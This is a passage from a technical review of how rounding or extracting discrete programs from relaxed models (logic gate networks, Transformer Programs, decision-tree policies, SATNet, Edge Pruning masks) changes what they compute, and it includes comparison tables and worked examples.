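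As the section on guarantees reported, entropy is a weak guide to those errors, and an estimate based on the loss gradient is a better one. Gerlach built a freezing rule on that estimate:

1. Train the blended network for an initial period.
2. Every 1,000 steps, estimate how the loss would change if each neuron switched to its argmax gate.
3. Smooth each estimate over time, because small batches of data make it noisy.
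4. Freeze a neuron once its smoothed estimate has predicted a lower loss three times in a row.

The rule determines when to freeze a neuron, but the gate used is always the argmax. Some gates with better estimates than the argmax seemed to beat it on the data used to pick them, but the advantage disappeared on separate data.

Gerlach compared six methods on two network families, each in a small and a medium size. The table gives the final discrete networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. Freezing began after 400,000 of 600,000 steps for the Compact networks and after 25,000 of 200,000 for the TreeLogicNet ones.

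| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round at the end | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
| Freeze all gates at once | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
| Freeze by estimated loss | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| Freeze each neuron by entropy | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 | 70.95 |
| Freeze each layer by entropy | 64.10 | 67.67 | 60.63 | 71.44 |
| CAGE | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 | 71.05 |

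Freezing every gate at once improved on rounding at the end for all four networks, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The more careful rule based on estimated loss did about as well. Layer-by-layer freezing was the best method for the largest network but the second worst for Compact-S.

That ranking also depended on whether the Compact networks' wiring search continued after freezing began. These networks learn their wiring by regularly trying new combinations of gates and inputs. When Gerlach stopped this search at the start of freezing, the result for layer-by-layer freezing on Compact-S rose from 64.10% to 65.99%. Changing the step at which freezing began also changed which method came first.

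Gerlach suggests that the networks benefit from working with discrete signals during training, and that the exact schedule matters less. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that blended training started to overfit in its last third. In that case, fixing the gates at step 400,000 would help even if the network didn't adapt afterwards. Stopping blended training at that step and then rounding the network would distinguish the two explanations, but this wasn't one of the six methods.

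### A small gap and a good network

A network of randomly chosen gates has no discretization gap if its forward pass uses those same gates, but it classifies only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Kim's trained networks also show that removing the gap doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each combination of forward pass and noise reached between 58.0% and 58.4% at its best temperature, whether or not it could have a gap. CAGE raised the best accuracy only to 58.6%. Its main benefit was that accuracy no longer depended on finding the right temperature.

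Hard choices solve one of the problems from earlier sections. If the forward pass uses the argmax gates and the inputs are binary, the network that researchers test during training is the same one that people later read, so fidelity is 100% and an audit of either network applies to both. Straight-through Gumbel comes close to this once nearly every neuron has converged to a single gate.

None of this shows that the gates are the best available, and by Gerlach's theorem, certainty about individual gates can't prove it. The experiments give a rough lower bound on the discrete optimality gap, measured in accuracy. For Compact-S, freezing all the gates at once produced discrete networks that averaged 66.41% accuracy. Rounding at the end therefore fell at least 1.8 points short of the best discrete network of that kind. CAGE, which leaves little or no gap between training and testing, fell at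 least 3.1 points short.

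## Do programs extracted from trained transformers compute what the transformers computed?

Rounding a logic gate network takes one step, but extracting a program from a transformer can take several, and any of them can change what the model computes. A transformer processes a series of tokens (words, letters or other symbols). Its attention heads copy information from one position in the series to another, and small networks then process each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, all the parts write to the same list of numbers, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed. The extraction methods in this section instead train transformers in which each part corresponds to a piece of code.

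### From attention heads to Python

The Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues keep separate, named variables at every position. The first two are the token and its position number. Each attention head or small network adds another variable and never overwrites an earlier one.

An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and has a table that pairs each possible query value with one key value. At each position, the head looks up its query in the table, finds the closest position with the matching key, and copies the value variable from there. If nothing matches, it reads the first token.

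One of their programs completes patterns such as a1b2b2a, where the answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. At each position, the first head copies the previous token, so the position holding the 1 also stores an a. The second head matches the final a to that stored a and copies the 1. The program made no errors on its test set.

The small networks are easy to convert because each reads only two variables. If each variable has k possible values, the converter runs the network on all k² combinations and prints the outputs as a lookup table.

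Friedman and colleagues train with soft attention and sample every choice of variable and every row of a head's table from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, whose temperature falls from 3 to 0.01. After training, they round each choice by argmax, make attention hard and translate the result into Python.

### Which transformer the program matches

Friedman and colleagues call the Python program "functionally identical" to the transformer. This is true of the rounded transformer, because the code covers every value each variable can take, but not necessarily of the blended transformer that gradient descent trained.

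The low final temperature makes each sample nearly discrete, but the samples can still differ. Suppose a head finishes training reading the token in 55% of samples and the position in 45%. The Python program takes the argmax, so it always reads the token. As with straight-through Gumbel, nothing guarantees that this program does as well as the average sample.

The paper reports accuracy after rounding but not for the blended model, so the size of the discretization gap is unknown. This matters less because the Python program replaces the blended model, and the researchers measured test accuracy on the discrete model itself.

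The equivalence also doesn't extend to a reader's summary of the code. In the pattern-completing program, the head that "copies the previous token" is a list of cases: position 2 reads position 1, position 3 reads position 2, and so on, except that position 9 reads position 0. The exception doesn't affect the second head, which never looks up the last position, but shortening the list to "previous token" would produce a slightly different program.

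### Programs that training misses

Friedman and colleagues tested rounded programs on seven small algorithmic tasks with sequences of up to 8 or 16 tokens. Five programs, including those for reversing and sorting a sequence, got more than 99% of tokens right. The other two got 98.4% right on a two-stage counting task called double histogram and 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. On a standard test of finding names in news articles, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and a standard transformer scored 70.5.

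The learned programs can be much more complicated than necessary. A person can write a sorting program with two layers of one head each, but the best learned one used three layers of eight heads each. In a smaller learned sorting program, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, which is a useful clue when combined with many others but is not a sorting algorithm.

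Performance dropped when the researchers trained new models on sequences of up to 16 tokens with 16 possible symbols. In the hardest setting, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below a standard transformer's. These models were trained on the longer sequences, so the drop wasn't a failure to extrapolate.

To find the cause, the researchers studied the task of reversing a sequence, which has a simple solution. The first head finds the end marker, whose position gives the length. A small network subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head fetches the token at the resulting position. The researchers set parts of a two-layer model to this solution by hand and trained the rest, which always included the inner weights of the small networks and the output weights. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting program in three runs.

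| Other parts left to training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables the small network reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's matching table | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's choice of variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's matching table | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's choice of variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

Starting the first head's matching table at random made little difference, so the paper's conclusion that training fails if even one attention component starts at random is too strong. The other three attention components did matter, and each involves choices that have to fit choices made elsewhere in the program.

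This is a rare case where researchers can measure the discrete optimality gap. A program of the same kind gets at least 99.9% of tokens right, while the one found from a random start gets about 24%, so the gap is about 76 points. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap to the optimization. The table supports this explanation, but it doesn't include the blended model's accuracy, so rounding may also account for some of the loss.

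Gradient descent had already struggled to find programs in *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a language for describing program-search problems so that the same problem could be given to four kinds of solver. One used gradient descent on a blended program, another used a linear relaxation, and the other two searched for discrete programs that satisfied logical constraints. The constraint solvers clearly did best, and they need no rounding because every solution they return is already a program. Gradient descent could stall with its weight spread over several settings, and the linear relaxation could return fractional solutions, neither of which can be read as a program. The paper also constructed a puzzle about the parities of neighboring bits in a ring, which the other solvers found easy, and proved that the blended version has exponentially many local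 optima. Adding noise to the gradients helped considerably.

### A gate between two kinds of attention

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed both the training and the model. During annealing, they gradually replace the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also add a second kind of attention, based on continuous scores, and combine it with the original table-based kind:

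attention = g × table-based attention + (1 − g) × score-based attention.

A small network sets the gate g according to how uncertain the table-based attention seems to be.

Accuracy on listing tokens by frequency rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Accuracy on double histogram rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% with the original method, so most or all of this improvement may reflect a poor baseline run. Changing the annealing alone shortened the frequency program to 920 lines but lowered its accuracy to 73.6%.

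Because of the gate, the extracted program may not compute what the model computes. The paper describes its extraction process as largely unchanged, and its sample programs contain matching tables but no gate. Suppose g is 0.7, the table selects position 3 and the scores select position 5. The model then receives 70% of one value and 30% of the other, while the code reads only position 3. If the gate is still active when the researchers measure accuracy, they are measuring a model that the printed code doesn't fully describe.

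Another change adds learned position values to the numbers that some heads process. The original converter relied on those numbers being integers in a known range. Friedman and colleagues had warned that learned numerical inputs might make it impossible to convert the small networks by listing every case. A shorter program is easier to read, but being shorter isn't evidence that it matches the model.

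### Formulas fitted after annealing

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aims for shorter algebraic programs and accepts more approximation to get them. Each variable is a single number. Attention heads fetch numbers from other positions, small networks usually combine two numbers into one, and the output is a weighted sum of the variables. Annealing from a temperature of 10 to 0.1, with the same shift to sparsemax, makes the choices of inputs and positions nearly discrete. The extraction then makes three further approximations:

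1. It compares each attention head with two standard patterns, "always read the number a fixed distance back" and "read the largest or smallest recent number". If the head fits one of them closely enough to pass a threshold, the program uses that pattern everywhere.
2. It replaces each small network with a formula. Symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas that fit data, looks for one that reproduces the network's outputs on a sample of inputs.
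3. It drops variables with small weights in the final sum, then traces the remaining ones back to the original input.

Symbolic regression works as a second rounding step. The first rounding selects from options already in the model, while symbolic regression produces a formula from outside the model, chosen because its outputs match the model's.

To check whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the simplified program computes x + y − 2xy, where x and y are those bits. A relaxed logic network uses the same formula for XOR, and it is correct for all four inputs.

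The program for AND is odder. For bits a and b, the printed code is equivalent, apart from a tiny constant, to

0.48a + 0.49b + 0.076 × (3.28(a − 0.49)/(b − 0.52) − 3.06).

The formula gives about 0.003 for 00, 01 and 10, and 1.003 for 11, so rounding to the nearest whole number always gives the right answer. But the small network can't compute a function like this, because the formula divides by zero when b is 0.52, while the network's output is always finite. The network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them and applies a simple nonlinear function. So although the formula matches the network on the four inputs in the task, it would be wrong to conclude that the transformer computes AND by division.

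### How well the extracted programs do

Zhang and colleagues extracted programs from their Discrete Transformer for 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and 20 of the programs had an accuracy of 1.00. In their comparison, MIPS solved 21 of the 24 tasks perfectly. Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS in 2024 for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. MIPS approximates a trained network's continuous internal state with whole numbers and then applies symbolic regression. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't process. The benchmark favors both methods because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the available operators can't express.

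The four failures seem to come from training. The table compares the extracted programs' typical error with the square root of the transformers' average training loss, which is in the same units.

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's error | Transformer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Simulating a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
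| Adding binary numbers | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

Extraction appears to have added little error, though the comparison is rough because the training losses are averages over three runs. The close match suggests that the program's error measures its distance from the correct answers, though the paper presents it as a test of fidelity to the transformer. Where the program and the transformer are both often wrong, as in division by 3, similar amounts of error don't show that they give the same wrong answers.

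Some of the programs also depend on the length of the training sequences. One computes a running total by adding the number nine places back to the latest total. This works because every input has ten numbers, which puts the next number to add nine places behind the latest total. The distance would be different for inputs of another length.

Transformers trained on the same task can also yield different programs. For one physics task, a four-layer transformer produced a 96-line program. Adding a penalty on the output weights reduced it to 34 lines with hardly any error. For finding the larger of two numbers, the program usually compares them by arithmetic, but a transformer without the small networks learned to select the larger number by attention.

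### Heads that match no pattern

Some attention heads fit neither standard pattern. Zhang and colleagues say that these heads don't affect the final programs, because their outputs are negligible or unused. In the AND task, one head had a disordered pattern, but tracing the program showed that no later part used its output and that the final sum excluded it.

This is good evidence for a head that is fully disconnected, since its output can't influence the answer. A negligible weight is weaker evidence, because a small weight can matter if the variable is large or if many small terms add up. But when the researchers compared three programs with and without the small output weights, dropping those weights didn't increase the error.

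A head might also match no pattern because the list of patterns is too short. On a task of looking up a value by its key, the extracted program was almost exact after the researchers added a pattern for matching keys. On a task of averaging all the numbers so far, they kept soft attention and treated averaging as a separate operation. Blending positions was the correct algorithm for that task, and restricting the head to a single position would have destroyed it.

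### Function first, structure later

The training curves of Zhang and colleagues give the most direct comparison of blended and rounded transformers in this work. On five tasks, they tracked the blended model's loss and the extra loss when it used argmax choices instead. They also tracked the share of choices about which variables to read where the top option was already the same as at the end of training.

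The blended model's loss fell first. The extra loss from rounding fell slightly later, as the choices settled on their final winners, and the delay was clearest on two harder physics tasks. Agreement with the final choices has to reach 100% at the end by definition, so only its timing is informative. For a while, then, the model could do the task well, but the program a person would have read from it could not. A low training loss is therefore no sign that the program is ready to extract. (These curves test only the argmax step, not the fitted formulas.)

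Annealing must last long enough for this process. Lengthening it from 25 to 50 epochs cut the four-layer transformer's loss on one of the physics tasks from 0.0037 to 0.0000024, though some of that improvement could come from longer training.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which kept total training time fixed. The system learns its own programming language. One network reads examples of inputs and outputs and writes a program as a series of learned instructions, and another carries out the instructions one at a time. In a task that involves shifting a list to the left, instruction 231 came to mean a shift of one place and instruction 476 a shift of two.

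All the models in the test trained for 100,000 steps, and only the length of the annealing changed.

| Annealing steps | Accuracy on familiar shifts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 or more | 100% |

The model trained for 99,000 more steps after the fastest annealing and still got nothing right. This fits the earlier finding that a low temperature can lock in bad choices, although here the networks also had to learn what each instruction meant.

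Removing the Gumbel noise also sharply reduced accuracy on new kinds of programs, from 97% for the full system to 76% without noise in the choice of instructions, and to 5% without noise in the network that carries them out. Macfarlane and colleagues suggest that noise helps the system form discrete instructions that it can recombine. These results concern generalization, so they don't conflict with the finding that logic networks can close their discretization gap without noise.

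The system needs a further search to solve new problems. The search starts from the first network's guess and adjusts the blended program by gradient descent until the program fits the examples. After training on shifts of one to five places, the system solved 99% of problems with shifts of six to ten with the search and none without it. For a shift of eight, the paper prints the program as 231 four times followed by 476 twice, which correctly adds up to eight.

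But Macfarlane and colleagues run the blended version, not the printed program, because rounding the blend might change its behavior. The 99% is therefore the blend's accuracy, and the printed instructions describe the blend.

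## Do decision trees, rules and program-like policies keep their performance when made discrete?

Programs that control a robot or a vehicle are a harder test of rounding than programs that classify images, because each action affects what the program sees next. If rounding changes one steering decision, the car may reach a position that never came up in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. In published comparisons, policies have lost anywhere from none to nearly all of their reward when rounded.

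### Blended branches and blended programs

The one-line pole-balancing program from the first section pushes left whenever its weighted sum is above zero. In a state where the sum is 0.4, the sigmoid used in training makes the relaxed policy push left only 60% of the time. Multiplying every number in the sum by 10 would raise that probability to 98% without changing what the rounded program does, which depends only on the sum's sign. Training can therefore make a condition closer to discrete just by making its coefficients larger.

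A relaxed policy can also blend programs with different structures. Suppose training gives a weight of 0.7 to a program with one test and 0.3 to a program with two. In a state where the first program pushes left and the second pushes right, the relaxed policy pushes left 70% of the time, even if every condition is hard. These weights are the same in every state, whereas a soft condition mixes its two branches most evenly near its threshold.

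Rounding such a policy selects one structure and makes its soft conditions hard. A training method can prepare the policy for only one of these changes.

In Hu and colleagues' language, every program is a chain of tests. If a test holds, the program takes an action. Otherwise, it moves on to the rest of the chain. The only structural choice is the depth of the chain, which can be at most six.

### What discarding programs costs

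Hu and colleagues derive a formula for the cost of picking one structure. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. Then

J(rounded) − J(relaxed) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [m × (Q_keep − Q_del)].

Here m is the total probability of the discarded programs. Q_keep is the expected total reward from following the kept program for one step and the relaxed policy afterwards, and Q_del is the same for the discarded programs.

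Take a task with only one state and γ = 0.9, so that 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Program A earns 1 per step and program B earns 3. A relaxed policy that follows A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 earns 1.6 per step, for a total of 16. Argmax keeps A, which earns a total of 10. The formula gives the same loss of 6:

- Q_keep = 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.4
- Q_del = 3 + 0.9 × 16 = 17.4
- 10 × 0.3 × (15.4 − 17.4) = −6

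If the weights were reversed, argmax would keep B and the total would rise from 24 to 30. If both programs earned the same, discarding either would not change the total.

In a task with many states, the average covers the states that the rounded program visits. A program might do well in the states that the relaxed policy usually reached but badly in the states that the program itself reaches.

The formula doesn't cover any performance lost by hardening the soft conditions, because the derivation leaves them soft in the kept program.

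### Fine-tuning after rounding

Hu and colleagues compare their method with π-PRL, which Qiu and Zhu introduced in 2022. π-PRL trains a blend of programs, keeps the most probable depth, replaces the sigmoids with hard thresholds, and then fine-tunes the result. Fine-tuning adjusts the program's numbers but can't restore the tests that rounding removed.

In the Ant RandomGoal task, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a randomly placed target. In the run that Hu and colleagues use as their main example, π-PRL and their own method, DiPRL, performed about equally well for the first half of training. π-PRL then rounded its policy, and its performance dropped suddenly. It spent the second half of training on fine-tuning but never recovered the lost performance.

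The table gives averages over three runs. The uncertainty column is the entropy of π-PRL's structure just before rounding, scaled to a maximum of 1. The other columns give rewards, where higher is better, except in the last row, where they give the final distance from the target.

| Task | Uncertainty | π-PRL relaxed | π-PRL rounded | π-PRL fine-tuned | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 0.784 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
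| DoorKey (unlock a door, reach a goal) | 0.767 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Pusher2D (push a puck) | 0.407 | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (run and jump) | 0.004 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze (walk through a maze) | 0.785 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |
| Ant RandomGoal (distance) | 0.490 | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning recovered all the performance lost to rounding on DoorKey and Pusher2D, but only about a third of it on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze. π-PRL may have done worse partly because its programs lost structure. Its final MountainCar programs had an average depth of 1.3, compared with 3.7 for DiPRL. Like the score of a retrained DARTS design, a good score after fine-tuning shows that the final program is good, but it doesn't show that rounding preserved the relaxed policy's behavior.

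Uncertainty about the structure was a poor predictor of how much performance fell after rounding. It was high on MountainCar, where rounding lowered the score by only 6 points, and on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, where the rounded program still earned the maximum score. This is consistent with the formula, because discarding a program does no harm if the kept one is just as valuable. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, π-PRL had nearly converged on one structure, yet rounding lowered the score by about 1,100 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the hard thresholds, which the formula leaves out.

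### Penalizing an undecided structure

DiPRL trains the same kind of blend but adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = α × (entropy of the structure − target entropy).

The coefficient α starts very small. It rises while the entropy is above a target of 10% of the maximum and falls once the entropy is below that target, so the program can explore different depths early on. By the entropy bound from the section on guarantees, a policy that only just met the target could still lose up to 16% of its probability at rounding, but the measured entropies ended up much lower, at most 2.4% of the maximum on any task.

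As with logic networks, a smaller loss at rounding doesn't guarantee a better result. In the one-state example, moving the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.01 would cut the loss from 6 to 0.2, but the rounded policy would still be program A, with a total of 10. The penalty improves the final program only if training selects a better structure or continues long enough to improve the one it selects.

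DiPRL evidently helped on several tasks, since its programs clearly beat the fine-tuned ones on MountainCar, DoorKey and the two Ant tasks. On others there was little or nothing to gain. Both methods earned the maximum on CartPole. In landing a simulated spacecraft, DiPRL scored 260 and π-PRL 257, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, DiPRL beat π-PRL but scored slightly below the decision-tree method DTSemNets. On Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL earned much less reward than the relaxed π-PRL policy, although its robot finished closer to the goal.

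How much reward is lost to rounding depends on the strength of the penalty, α. On DoorKey, rounding cut the reward from 0.62 to 0.13 when α was fixed at 0.01, but barely changed it when α was fixed at 0.5. With automatic tuning, the reward stayed at 0.95. A target of zero entropy lowered the DoorKey score to 0.61, probably because it forced a choice too early.

Two results on MountainCar suggest caution about all these numbers. The rounded program scored −173.7 with no penalty and −114.8 with the target set to the maximum entropy, although in the second case α should stay at its minimum of about 0.00005. Either a tiny penalty is enough on this task, or three runs are too few to tell the methods apart.

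DiPRL has no penalty for soft conditions, so its success on HalfCheetah Hurdle is difficult to explain, since hard thresholds supposedly ruined π-PRL's performance there. DiPRL's conditions may have hardened because their coefficients grew, but this is a guess, because Hu and colleagues compare DiPRL before and after rounding only on the tasks with discrete actions.

### Soft trees and crisp trees

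A soft decision tree normally has a fixed shape, so it isn't a blend of programs of different depths. Its tests are soft, though, and each one usually combines all the features. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, turned such trees into ordinary ones in three steps:

1. In each test, keep only the feature with the largest weight.
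2. Replace the sigmoid with a hard threshold.
3. Give each leaf its most probable action.

The first step, keeping only the feature with the largest weight, can change a decision even if the test is already hard. Suppose a test asks whether 2x₁ + 1.9x₂ is above 1, and the input is x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The sum is 1.91, so the soft test sends 71% of the weight down the "yes" branch, and a hard version sends the input down the same branch. Keeping only x₁ leaves the test 2x₁ > 1, which sends the input down the "no" branch. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units, so measuring x₂ on a different scale could change which feature is kept.

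*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still uses this procedure, keeping the feature with the largest weight after training.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) both compared this kind of rounding with training a hard tree from the start. The table gives some of the average rewards from the three papers. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the settings differ.

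| Paper | Task | Soft tree | Soft tree, rounded | Tree trained hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Balance a pole | 500 | 499.5 | – |
| Silva and colleagues | Land a spacecraft | 98 | −88 | – |
| Paleja and colleagues | Balance a pole | 1,000 | 5 | 984 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Land a spacecraft | 226 | −452 | 192 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Keep a car in its lane | 465 | −43,526 | 374 |
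| Marton and colleagues | Balance a pole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Marton and colleagues | Swing up a pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
| Marton and colleagues | Land a spacecraft | −124 | −221 | −57 |

Rounding a trained tree lowered its score on the CartPole task by half a point in Silva and colleagues' work and by 372 points in Marton and colleagues' work. A good result for one tree is therefore weak evidence that another will keep its performance when rounded.

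None of these comparisons separates the effect of dropping features from the effect of hardening the tests. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, come close to isolating the hardening, because their rounded trees keep every feature in every test. Before applying the method to bridge maintenance, they tried it on an artificial problem with two features and four classes, using trees with 63 tests.

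| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy (%) | Rounded tree accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90 | 27.05 |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35 | 83.10 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55 | 76.05 |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70 | 80.65 |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85 | 91.80 |

Rounding a soft tree trained with the temperature fixed at 1 lowered accuracy by about 7 points. When the temperature was annealed from 1 to 0.01, rounding lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points, a net difference of one example in a test set of 2,000, and the rounded tree did better than any soft tree trained at a fixed temperature. On this problem, annealing therefore prevented nearly all of the loss from rounding soft conditions. It doesn't address the loss of features, and a test that combines many features is harder to read.

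### Trees that stay hard during training

Paleja et al. and Marton et al. use the straight-through estimator to remove both problems. At each test in the tree, the forward pass uses one feature and takes one branch. The policy in Marton et al.'s method, SYMPOL, is an ordinary decision tree throughout training.

These results also give a lower bound on the discrete optimality gap. In the lane-keeping task of Paleja and colleagues, the rounded tree and a tree trained in discrete form both had 16 leaves and 61 parameters. The tree trained in discrete form earned 374, so the rounded tree fell at least 43,900 points short of the best tree of that size, even though the soft tree it came from had a good policy.

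Paleja and colleagues also tried adding Gumbel noise to the choices, which lowered the reward in all six comparisons. Making the noisy trees crisp lowered it further in five of them.

A drawback of hard training is that when an update changes a test near the top of the tree, many states suddenly lead to different leaves. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience before each update as training proceeds, up to 128 times as many steps as at the start. Even so, it scored −57 on a spacecraft landing task, whereas an ordinary neural network scored 241.

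A reader can trust a tree trained with SYMPOL as an account of the policy. Marton and colleagues trained one in a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but its split conditions showed that the agent was following the wall and avoiding lava, without looking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as a reader of the tree could have predicted.

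*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that crisp trees can do much worse than the soft trees they came from. It instead improves crisp trees directly, without relaxation, by repeatedly fitting them with standard tree-growing methods. A decision-tree method beat the neural networks in 4 of the paper's 17 test environments.

### Checking extracted rules against the learned solver

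Researchers can sometimes check extracted logical rules on every possible case. SATNet, a neural network layer from 2019, learns rules such as those of Sudoku from solved puzzles. It stores them in a matrix S with one row per clause (a condition such as "this cell is not 4 or that cell is not 4"). Each entry should be 1 if a variable appears in the clause, −1 if its negation appears and 0 if neither does, but after training the entries are arbitrary numbers. SATNet also relaxes the variables, replacing each true or false value with a vector of length 1 that can point in any direction.

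Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, trained SATNet on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 99.89% of the test puzzles. They then rounded the entries of the learned weight matrix S to 1, −1 and 0, trying every possible threshold, and gave each resulting set of clauses to an exact solver. None of these sets solved any of the test puzzles. When they instead wrote the correct rules into S by hand, SATNet solved only 54% of the puzzles.

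This happens because SATNet uses S only through the product C = SᵀS, which has one entry for each pair of variables. Some correct sets of clauses cancel out in this product. For example, for the rule that one bit is the XOR of two others, every entry of C that matters is zero.

So Li and colleagues extract the rules from C instead. SATNet looks for the arrows v that minimize

Σ cᵢⱼ · (vᵢ · vⱼ).

When two variables have definite values, the product vᵢ · vⱼ is 1 if their arrows point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive cᵢⱼ is then a preference for the two values to differ, a negative cᵢⱼ is a preference for them to match, and the size of cᵢⱼ is the strength of that preference. Li and colleagues translate these preferences into weighted clauses and use an exact solver to find the best assignment of true and false. This makes the variables discrete but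 leaves the learned weights unchanged.

On the 4×4 grid, this solved every test puzzle. The researchers also verified that the extracted rules give the right answer for all 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no redundant clues. The rules therefore solve puzzles better than SATNet does, but they describe its behavior slightly inaccurately, because they solve the nine or so test puzzles that it gets wrong. They capture the preferences that SATNet learned but not the errors in its approximate search.

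The method is less conclusive on ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, where SATNet solved 88.3% of the puzzles. The extracted formula has hundreds of thousands of clauses, so nobody could read it in full, and the solvers could neither verify it nor find a counterexample within hours. Li and colleagues found that each of SATNet's wrong answers satisfied the formula less well than the correct answer did. This shows that SATNet's search failed on those puzzles, but some other wrong answer might still satisfy the formula better than the correct one.

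Later work changes when or how the rounding happens. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) adds a training penalty that pushes the rules' weights towards binary values, much as DiPRL pushes its policy towards one structure. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) learns a cost for each combination of values, then rounds the costs, starting with the largest, by forbidding combinations that never occur in the training solutions. This method recovered the exact rules of Sudoku and solved every test puzzle.

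## Does a circuit found with learned masks describe the model it came from?

A circuit found in a language model only describes the model, which keeps running, whereas a decision tree can itself run as the policy. Some circuit searches train soft masks and then round them to hard ones. Errors can enter both when the soft masks are applied to the original model and when they are rounded.

### How Edge Pruning trains its masks

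Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts a mask z on every connection (or edge) in the model. The mask blends the signal from the real prompt (z = 1) with the signal from an altered prompt (z = 0). Training minimizes the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two are identical. The masks are therefore optimized to reproduce the original model's predictions, including its mistakes.

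Each mask has a trainable logit a. On every training step, the method draws a value for the mask from the hard concrete distribution:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid(⅔ · log(u/(1 − u)) + a).
3. Set z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The third step sets z to exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and to exactly 1 when s is above 11/12. With a = 5, about 98% of draws are exactly 1. But the clipping rarely sets an undecided mask to 0 or 1. With a = −0.34, the median draw is 0.4, and about 94% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1.

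If imitation were the only goal, the best circuit would be the whole model, so the loss also includes a sparsity penalty. If r is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target,

penalty = λ₁ · (t − r) + λ₂ · (t − r)².

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows as long as the circuit is below the target. The target starts at 0 and rises during training. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend ending with a target above 1, which no circuit can reach, so that the pressure to remove edges never stops.

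### How an edge at 0.4 disappears

Suppose the model must choose between two names, and its score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. One edge adds 5 to the score when it carries the signal from the real prompt. The altered prompt's answer is the other name, so the edge subtracts 5 when it carries that prompt's signal. The rest of the circuit adds 3.

| Mask on the edge | Edge's contribution | Total score | Probability of the right name |
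|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −5 | −2 | 0.12 |

With a mask value of 0.4, the edge blocks enough of the misleading signal for the masked model to get the answer right, and it adds less to the sparsity penalty than it would at 1. Gradient descent may well leave the value at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 then removes the edge, and the rounded circuit picks the wrong name.

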